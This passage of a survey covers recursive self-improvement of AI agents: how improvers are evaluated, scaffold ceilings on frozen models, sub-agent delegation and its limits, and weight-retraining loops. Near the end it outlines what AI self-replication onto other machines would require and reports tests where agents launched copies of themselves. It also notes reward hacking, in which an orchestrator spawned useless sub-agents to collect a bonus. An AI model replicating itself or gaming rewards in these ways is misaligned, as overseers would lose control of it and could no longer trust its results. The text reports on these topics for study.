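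Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test if both improvers get the same budget. They proved that when the agent's state fully determines the improver, no number of ordinary runs can replace the test. Each version of the agent is then always paired with the same improver, so the data can't separate the improver's effect from the agent's.

Starting both improvers from agents with equal scores is not enough either. In their example, two agents both score zero, but any improver would raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. A later improver that worked on the second agent would seem 0.7 better than an early one that worked on the first, although the two improvers are equally good.

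The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed improver tests whether letting the improver change helps. It does not isolate the improver's skill, because the fixed and evolving improvers soon have different agents to work on.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early formal version of a recursive improver built on a language model. Their improver I is a program. It takes a scoring function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

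s′ = I(u, s, L).

The improver's own score, which they call its meta-utility, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

An improver is therefore a program with a scoring function, which is exactly the kind of thing an improver can work on. The recursive step hands the improver its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

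The first improver simply prompted the model for several improved versions of a solution and returned the one that scored highest. The main test task was a puzzle about labeled strings of ten bits. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits adds up to an odd or even number, but some labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings.

With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3 percent. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible changes but implemented them badly. One type of edit replaced bits of text at random. A short puzzle solution might survive this, but it usually broke the improver's longer code.

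GPT-4's rewritten improvers used standard search methods, such as keeping the few best solutions and developing each of them further. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and compared it with the original on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| New task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
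| Quadratic assignment | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Both improvers started from the same solutions, so this works as a swap test, though it covers only one improved version, which the researchers picked because it had done well. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider the system full recursive self-improvement, since the language model never changed. All three models are long out of date, and the experiment matters today mainly for its definitions and as an early sign that this kind of loop can make the improver worse if the model is too weak.

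### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps an improver that does well on ordinary tasks, on the assumption that it will also be good at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent rely on a similar assumption when they favor parents with high benchmark scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scorers have better descendants in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, and found that the link is weak.

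They borrowed the term "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the score one would expect from the best member of its clade by the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over all agents a′ in the final clade of a,

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. Wang and colleagues proved that a system with perfect knowledge of this quantity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, in a simplified setting where only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs cost nothing.

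A real search has no access to an agent's future descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the quantity by pooling all the test results in the agent's clade so far. Say one agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 7 and 8. The pooled estimate is 19 out of 30, or 63 percent. Another agent passes 5 of 10 but its children pass only 3 and 4, for an estimate of 40 percent. The second agent scores higher itself, but the machine would usually choose the first as the next parent. It chooses at random, with odds that favor clades with high estimates but still give little-tested ones a chance. It also tests agents one task at a time, so a new agent that keeps failing does not use up a whole batch of tests.

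After the runs, the researchers looked up the best score among each agent's descendants and measured how well each system's selection signal had predicted it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none:

| Selection signal | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

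The last row excludes the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would have revealed the answer. The table gives more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.51, not far above the other two systems at 0.44 and 0.41. Its correlation on Polyglot rises to 0.87. So its advantage on SWE-bench depends a good deal on the weighting.

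The final scores differed only slightly. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent (32), and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors partway through, 50.0 percent (30). On Polyglot, they scored 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent respectively, up from 20.3 percent at the start.

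The reduction in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 hours on Polyglot, against 2,385. Part of the reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel rather than waiting for each to finish. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the model, the agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The resulting agent also did better than its ancestor on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, scoring 40.1 percent against 34.8.

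However, an agent with a sound basic design may have strong descendants even if it is no better than its rivals at making edits, because children inherit their parent's code. Wang and colleagues showed that benchmark scores are a poor way to choose parents, but we can't tell from their correlations how much of a clade's success came from better editing.

### Making the editing procedure editable

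The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a separate model a fixed prompt for finding the next improvement, and the agent cannot change that prompt. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent had a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier agents and a brief instruction to modify any part of the code. It could change prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but not the underlying model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing parent agents.

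The system worked on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. When the original meta agent made every edit, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. The starting score of zero on the paper task is a little misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and some of the early progress came from fixing that.

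They then tested whether the learned meta agents would help in a new domain, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured how much the test score rose from the starting task agent to the best agent produced in 50 rounds, and they kept the meta agent fixed during those rounds so that it could not improve further. The November 2026 version of the paper moves the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

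| Meta agent | Task agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Original | From the earlier domains | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| From the earlier domains | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| From the earlier domains | From the earlier domains | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test, since the two parts were transferred separately. Chen and colleagues had objected that the transfer experiment moved both parts together, so the benefit might have come from a better starting point. The separate transfers address that objection and are strong evidence that the improver had learned something useful beyond the domains it came from. The things it had built for itself included a log of scores across generations and a memory file with diagnoses and plans. One note described a version of the paper reviewer as the most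 accurate so far but too harsh, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one.

The comparison used a weak baseline, though. The original meta agent was so crude that in most runs it could not get the score above zero in 50 rounds. The task agent again started at zero because of the format of its answers, so an improver that reliably notices formatting faults would already have a large advantage. The gap mostly closed when the researchers ran the full self-modifying system for 200 rounds. It reached 0.640 starting from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The learned improver clearly gave a faster start, but it may not have led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

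### Other tests of a better improver

Few researchers run the swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, found by a search in October 2026, that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed that their improver got better, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, usually with a favorable result. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. One was the Self-Taught Optimizer, whose result Chen and colleagues recorded as mixed. In another, MetaRSI, the researchers improved two copies of a released system, each with a different version of the improver. The original version added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

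Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, which they call an ignition test, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that writes and tunes code for AI research tasks. A research agent built by human engineers originally did the rewriting. The researchers replaced it with one of the self-improved agents and ran each version three times for 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per version too few to support a conclusion, but more would have been too expensive.

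*SelfSearch* (2026) compared an evolving improver with a fixed one over whole runs and also found a modest effect. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. In one of the GPT lineages, the fixed improver did slightly better.

These figures come from different tests and can't be compared precisely, but the largest effects came from replacing very simple improvers. The Self-Taught Optimizer's first improver scored 54 points lower than its successor on 3SAT, and the hyperagents' original meta agent could barely do the job in the new domain. In the tests of MetaRSI, AIDE² and *SelfSearch*, revising the improver added no more than about three points or made no measurable difference.

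### The ceiling set by frozen weights

All the improvers in this section run on models whose weights stay fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how far such a system can go. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.)

Their argument begins with simple arithmetic. Let V be the quality of the system's work on a scale from 0 to 1, V₀ its starting value, and ηₜ the gain in round t. Since quality can't exceed 1, all the gains together can't exceed the room that was left at the start:

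η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

If the maximum score is 1, a system that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6. If it gained at least 0.05 every round, it would reach the maximum within twelve rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink toward zero. Gains can stay above some fixed amount forever only if there is no maximum score and the set of improvements within the system's reach keeps growing. The paper calls these two cases a stationarity dichotomy.

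To apply this to a frozen model, they make two assumptions:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can bring new improvements within reach while the weights θ stay the same.
2. Each set of weights has a limit, V*(θ), that the system cannot exceed with any scaffold the model is able to build.

It follows that the system levels off at or below V*(θ), and that going higher requires different weights or a different model architecture.

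The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The assumption is plausible because the model has to write every new tool, interpret every error message and think of every change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman who can rearrange the workshop and sharpen the tools but whose hands stay the same. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it went along. This approach did better than more structured methods with a strong model but worse with a medium one, much as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had diverged three years earlier.

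The limit is hard to determine, however, because a scaffold can contain more than the model's own knowledge. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), one model improved an agent that ran on another, gpt-oss-120b. On LawBench, the agent had to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. Edits to the scaffold, which added a conventional text classifier trained on example cases, raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 percent before progress stalled. The system then switched to training the weights of gpt-oss-120b and reached 70.1 percent.

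Scaffold edits alone seem to have reached a limit that training the weights overcame, but the edits stopped when progress stalled, so nobody knows whether different ones would have gone past 50 percent. Hebbar and colleagues describe running the solutions on the test cases to calculate the training reward, which probably makes the final score too high. The frozen model had also gained much of its first 36.5 points from a second, smaller model inside its scaffold, and that model's weights had been trained.

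A ceiling, if there is one, doesn't make progress below it predictable, because the inequality limits the sum of the gains but not their order. Gains of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and then 0.30 fit under a ceiling just as well as gains that shrink steadily. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check changes it couldn't check before, so a long plateau may end without any retraining, and gains could even accelerate for a while. Since nobody has measured V*(θ) for any model, nobody can tell from a plateau whether the system is near its limit or could improve sharply with one new tool. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a rewritten scaffold could add abilities without prompting a new safety assessment, because AI companies' safety policies mostly call for one after further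 training.

Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked the algebra but not the assumptions. One assumption is that quality has a maximum. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, even if the underlying ability keeps improving, so the argument does not apply to abilities without a natural upper limit.

The first assumption has some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three times as many tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold as in the plain one. With enough attempts, however, it might have solved the same tasks in the plain scaffold. In that case, the evolved scaffold made success more likely but didn't let the model solve anything it couldn't solve before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to test this. It would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, first running tests, then searching code, and finally writing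 tools and keeping them. At each stage, the experimenters would count the tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

The available data show gains leveling off, but the cause is unclear. When an agent with a Claude Sonnet model revised its solutions to SWE-bench tasks, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068, then 0.029. But the agent was revising its answers, not its scaffold, and the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were the harder ones. In 401 sessions of real software development with AI, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI coding tools, so it may be how editing works in general.

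## What happens when an agent spawns sub-agents

By March 2026, most major coding agents could start sub-agents, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Starting a sub-agent lets an agent do more at once, but it doesn't improve the agent or its model.

### One spawn from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, describes what happens when the agent hands over part of the job:

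1. The model requests a tool called Agent, just as it would request to open a file. The request contains a task description, such as "List every place where the payment code retries a failed charge."
2. The scaffold opens a new session. Its context contains standing instructions for this type of sub-agent, the task description, the definitions of its tools and usually the project's instruction file.
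3. The sub-agent works in its own loop. It may open forty files and run a dozen searches, all of which fill its own context and not the parent's.
4. It writes a final message. The scaffold disarms any text in it that imitates the scaffold's own control signals, then adds the message to the parent's context.
5. The sub-agent stops, and the parent continues with the report.

The new session does not contain the parent's conversation. If the parent has found that the double charges affect only one bank but leaves this out of the task description, the sub-agent starts without that information. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. By default, the parent can carry on with other work while the sub-agent runs, and it waits only if its next action depends on the report.

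*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage such teams, describes an orchestrator that chooses each sub-agent's role, model, tools and local context. The orchestrator picks from models already available and does not create a new one. In Claude Code, a general-purpose sub-agent normally runs on the parent's model, though Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests using cheaper models such as Haiku. OpenAI's *Subagents* guide for its coding agent, Codex, recommends a fast model for sub-agents that scan a lot of text and report back briefly.

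### What remains afterwards

Running a sub-agent does not change the model's weights, so ten sub-agents on the same model are ten sessions using the same weights. If one sub-agent works out how a program's payment code behaves, the other nine don't gain that information, and neither will a sub-agent that starts tomorrow.

What a sub-agent learns is lost unless it is recorded. Its report stays in the parent's context until the parent's session ends, and any changes it made to files remain. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each sub-agent's session, so the parent can usually reopen the session and ask a follow-up question.

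Developers can also give a sub-agent a memory folder that persists between conversations. At the start of each session, the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's main file, whichever is less. A sub-agent that reviews code could use this file to record recurring mistakes in a project. This is a small but lasting change to the scaffold, and it could make the sub-agent a better reviewer.

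Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent that tried out a badly described tool dozens of times, then rewrote the description to help other agents avoid the mistakes it had made. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. The benefit came from text the agent had saved, which an agent working alone could also have written.

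### Limits on depth, number and spending

In some products, a sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own, so one request can grow into a tree of agents. If every agent started ten others and the tree stopped after three layers, it would contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents.

By default, Claude Code allows three layers and up to 20 sub-agents at once. A sub-agent in the bottom layer cannot start another. If 20 are already running, the scaffold rejects further requests until one finishes, except in a special high-effort mode. These limits do not cap the total number of sub-agents over a long task, and there is no spending limit unless the developer sets one. If the limit is $5, then once the run has cost that much, the scaffold starts no more sub-agents, stops those still working in the background and ends the run.

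Other products have different defaults. OpenAI's Codex allows six open agent threads and one layer of sub-agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows each agent five active children and removes the tools for starting more once an agent reaches the maximum depth. Users can change these settings, and the companies change them too. Early versions of Claude Code did not let sub-agents start others, and a later version allowed five layers.

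Permissions also pass down the tree. A developer can give a code-review sub-agent only the tools for reading and searching, so its session has no editing tools. A Claude Code sub-agent can skip requests for human approval only if the main conversation can too.

The scaffold enforces these limits whatever the model tries to do. Instructions in a prompt are weaker. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code's standard prompt includes an instruction not to start sub-agents unless asked. Anthropic advises developers to set firm limits as well, because an instruction "only steers Claude". When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, even a firm limit works only if it is in code the agent cannot edit.

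### Anthropic's research team

The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 answers questions that require a lot of searching. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it, then starts several sub-agents that search different parts of the subject at the same time. The lead agent reads their reports and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

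A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the work among its sub-agents and found the board members.

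However, the team also used far more computing. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on a problem. A single agent given as many tokens as the team might have closed part of the gap, although it would have had to fit everything into one context.

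Early versions delegated badly. Some started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding rules to the prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
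|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 sub-agents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | Divided by responsibility |

The lead agent was instructed to give each sub-agent a goal, a report format and clear boundaries. Running sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest sub-agent in each group and could not redirect any of them while they worked.

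### An orchestrator trained to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI taught a model to delegate through training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes an "agent swarm" in which the model starts up to 100 sub-agents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. During training, the orchestrator's weights changed and the sub-agents' weights stayed frozen. The reward for each attempt was

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

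where r_perf measures how well the system did the whole task and the other two terms are temporary bonuses.

At first, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, because it did not yet know how to use sub-agents and so got little useful feedback from them. Moonshot AI calls this serial collapse. The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards starting sub-agents, but the orchestrator can earn it by starting dozens that have no useful task. The second bonus, r_finish, discourages this form of reward hacking by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents complete. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, so by the end only the result counts toward the reward.

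Moonshot AI also had to measure speed in a way that didn't reward activity for its own sake. It counted only the steps that hold up the final answer:

Critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ).

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's steps to those of its slowest sub-agent. Using another sub-agent therefore lowers the total only if the slowest sub-agent then takes fewer steps.

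On broad search tasks, a single agent needed three to more than four times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same result, and the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster. The swarm for the next model, K2.6, can have 300 sub-agents and take 4,000 steps, but Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the same maximum speedup of 4.5 times.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no commercial system with a trained orchestrator documented more openly than Moonshot AI's, but judged that the company had not published enough for others to repeat the training. The training made the model better at delegating, but starting more sub-agents after its release did not improve it further.

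### The cost of one agent and of ten

Time and cost can diverge. In a made-up example, the task is to find the board members of 100 companies. Each company takes three steps, and each step takes ten seconds and uses 2,000 tokens. A million tokens cost $5. Using one agent takes 300 steps, or 50 minutes, and costs $3.

Now an orchestrator gives ten companies to each of ten sub-agents. It needs five steps to divide the work and eight to combine the results. Each sub-agent spends two steps getting started and thirty on its companies. The critical steps are

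(5 + 32) + 8 = 45,

so the answer arrives after seven and a half minutes. The total number of steps rises only from 300 to 333, because the same searches now happen side by side.

Real teams waste more effort than this. If the ten agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, the ratio that follows from Anthropic's averages, they would take 1,125 steps in all. Spread evenly, that is about 111 steps per sub-agent, and the job would take nearly 21 minutes. A single sub-agent that gets stuck can also hold up an otherwise efficient team:

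| Arrangement | Critical steps | Time | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 300 | 50 min | 600,000 | $3.00 |
| Ten sub-agents, little waste | 45 | 7.5 min | 666,000 | $3.33 |
| Ten, one stuck for an extra 60 steps | 105 | 17.5 min | 786,000 | $3.93 |
| Ten, at Anthropic's token ratio | about 124 | about 21 min | 2,250,000 | $11.25 |

In the last case, the user pays $8.25 more to save about 29 minutes. That may be worth it for a lawyer waiting for an answer, but not for a report that runs overnight. If every step depended on the one before, the ten sub-agents would save no time.

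The example is somewhat unfair to the team because it counts every step as using the same amount of compute. A model has to process its whole context at each step, so the later steps of one long session usually take more compute than those of ten short ones.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of using more computation. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total step limit, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks.

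The table shows two of their four team designs. In one, an orchestrator directs the others and combines their results. In the other, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers together. The changes are relative to the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
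| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all four designs and all six benchmarks was −0.3 percent, but individual results included very large gains and losses. Small differences in the SWE-bench and command-line rows mean little because each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

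The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, separate sub-agents could research regulatory news, company filings and operations without needing one another's results, while a single agent went through the sources one after another and did not search widely enough. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. Only the crafting agent was necessary, and the messages between agents used up steps that it needed.

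Software falls in between. Several agents can search a codebase at once, but a bug fix is often one small edit that depends on everything they found. This fits the slight losses on SWE-bench and Anthropic's remark that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research does.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. There is then less left to gain, while the coordination overhead stays the same. This threshold is a rough guide at best. On the office tasks, where the single agent solved 62.9 percent, a team whose members talked directly to each other still did 5.6 percent better. On the command-line tasks, the single agent was well below the threshold, but the orchestrator lowered performance. The statistical model behind the threshold explained 37 percent of the variation in scores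 on data it had not seen, though it predicted the best design for 87 percent of new combinations.

In the study, agents working separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. The amplification measure also lost its predictive value once the researchers took other measures of coordination into account.

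The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well delegate better. Equal-budget comparisons are also too narrow for many users. A company with a hard problem and plenty of money wants to know whether more agents will solve it at all, and Anthropic's larger gain came from a system that was free to spend more.

Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, from 13 November 2026, describes work on open problems in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning by a multi-agent feature of Antigravity, Google's software development tool. Human experts collaborated on all of this work, so any success is evidence about people and agents working together. Measuring how much the extra agents contributed would require a comparison with one agent, or with experts using one agent.

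### A model that calls itself

Sub-agents can also help when the input is too long for one context. GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, but its answers get worse well before it reaches that limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoided the problem by keeping the input outside the model's context:

1. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a running Python session. It gives the model only basic information, such as the length of the input and how it begins.
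2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the input or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can send any piece to another model session and store the answer in a new variable.
4. The model sees a shortened printout of what happened and writes more code. It repeats this until it stores a final answer.

An ordinary orchestrator has to write every task description itself, which limits how many tasks it can delegate. When an agent can start sub-agents from code, a few lines can go through a list of 5,000 customer complaints and start a session for each.

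The experiments varied how deeply calls could be nested. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call other sessions. At depth 1, it can call ordinary model sessions. At greater depths, the sessions it calls can split up their own inputs in the same way. The tests with GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls, so the model was not strictly calling itself.

Two of the four main benchmarks show how the results varied. OOLONG-Pairs questions require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, and CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large codebases. Qwen3-Coder is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

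| | OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA, GPT-5 | CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Depth 0 | 43.9 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 | 58.0 | 44.0 |

More than half of GPT-5's rise from 0.1 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs came at depth 0, without any sub-agents, so much of the benefit came from letting the model handle the input with code. Deeper calls added further large gains, although the benchmark has only 20 questions. The average cost per question rose from 16 cents for the model alone to 39 cents at depth 3.

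Deeper calls did not help Qwen3-Coder on either benchmark. It often made syntax errors in its code, and at greater depths so did the sessions it called. On another benchmark, a set of questions about 1,000 documents, its score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3, which limited the drop in its average over the four benchmarks to about 1.5 points.

The method can save money. Reading all 1,000 documents would have required GPT-5 mini to process 6 to 11 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $1.50 to $2.75 per question. The recursive system with GPT-5 at depth 1 cost 99 cents on average because it used code to narrow down what it had to read. But some runs cost far more than usual when the system had trouble finding an answer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the cost of calls could rise steeply.

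They also tried the system on long chains of reasoning with the later model GPT-5.2. At depth 1, the overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the scores rose to 65.6 percent overall and 32.0 percent on mathematics. The model could evidently solve many of the parts but was poor at dividing the problems into them, and the researchers' hints partly made up for this.

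All of this is recursion in the programmer's sense. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack of contexts, and the running model sees only the top one. A child solves its subproblem, returns the answer to the level below and disappears. The calls don't change any weights, though Zhang and colleagues separately improved a small model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 recorded runs.

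### Three things called spawning

People use "spawning" for delegation, for making an edited copy of an agent, and for self-replication onto other machines. These have very different consequences:

| | Delegation | Edited copy | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | A session | A version of the scaffold | An installation on another machine |
| What changes in the agent | Nothing | Its code, prompts or tools | Nothing, unless it also edits the copy |
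| How long it lasts | Usually one task | As long as the archive keeps it | Until someone stops it or the machine fails |

Delegation to sub-agents is common in coding and research tools, and it can make a self-improvement loop faster. ELITE, for instance, tries seven edits in each round, and seven sub-agents could work on them at once. If this cut a round from seven hours to two, the loop would run three and a half times as fast. But the next round would also take two hours, and the edits would be no better. Parallel research agents offer the same kind of speedup. For the gains to compound, the system would have to use the time saved to find changes that make later rounds even faster or better.

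The Darwin Gödel Machine adds edited copies of agents to its archive. Unlike a sub-agent, a copy does not work for or report to its parent, the agent it was copied from. Each copy inherits its parent's edits, so improvements can build up from one copy to the next. A sub-agent does not inherit edits unless someone saves them.

To self-replicate, an agent would have to install a working copy of itself on another computer and start it there. A complete copy needs both the scaffold and the weights. The scaffold is a small set of files, but a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and needs powerful processors to run. The weights of models like Claude and GPT-5 stay on the servers that run them, and the agent only exchanges text with those servers. Such an agent could copy its scaffold to a new machine, but the copy would still depend on the same provider,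 which could block its account. Agents that run on openly downloadable weights do not face this obstacle.

Researchers have tested self-replication mainly in controlled environments, often one step at a time, such as getting access to the weights, obtaining a machine, installing the model or keeping it running. Agents have completed many of these steps, and some with access to open weights have launched working copies of themselves. The researchers generally supplied the tools and machines, or set up computers with known security holes. These tests do not establish that copies can pay for their own hardware and keep running for months while people try to remove them, which is much harder.

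## Loops that retrain a model's weights

Some loops improve the underlying model's weights, and in several the retrained model runs the next round. The published experiments last only a few rounds or one training run, and most use models small enough for a research group to train. When researchers ran the loops for longer, the gains often flattened.

When people say that an AI improved its own weights, they can mean different setups. In SIA, Hebbar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide how to train another model, gpt-oss-120b, while Claude's own weights stayed the same. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, plan, do and judge the work, then trained that same model on the results. Only the second setup lets a round of training produce a model that is better at improving itself.

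### How a model can learn from its own output

A model can learn from its own text because selecting the correct attempts adds new information. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time will usually solve it at least once in ten attempts. If a test picks out the correct attempts and the model trains on them, it can learn to solve such problems more often on the first try. A problem that the model never solves yields no examples, so the loop has to work up to hard problems through easier ones.

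Ren and colleagues sort weight updates by the source of the training signal, which can be examples the model generates, judgments it makes, or experience from an environment, such as a program that runs the model's code. The model's judgments are available for any task, including research reports that no automatic test can grade, but its mistakes in judgment go directly into the training data.

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so several of these experiments train a small add-on called an adapter. Large language models store most of their weights in big tables, or matrices. In simplified form, an adapter changes a matrix W to

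W′ = W + BA,

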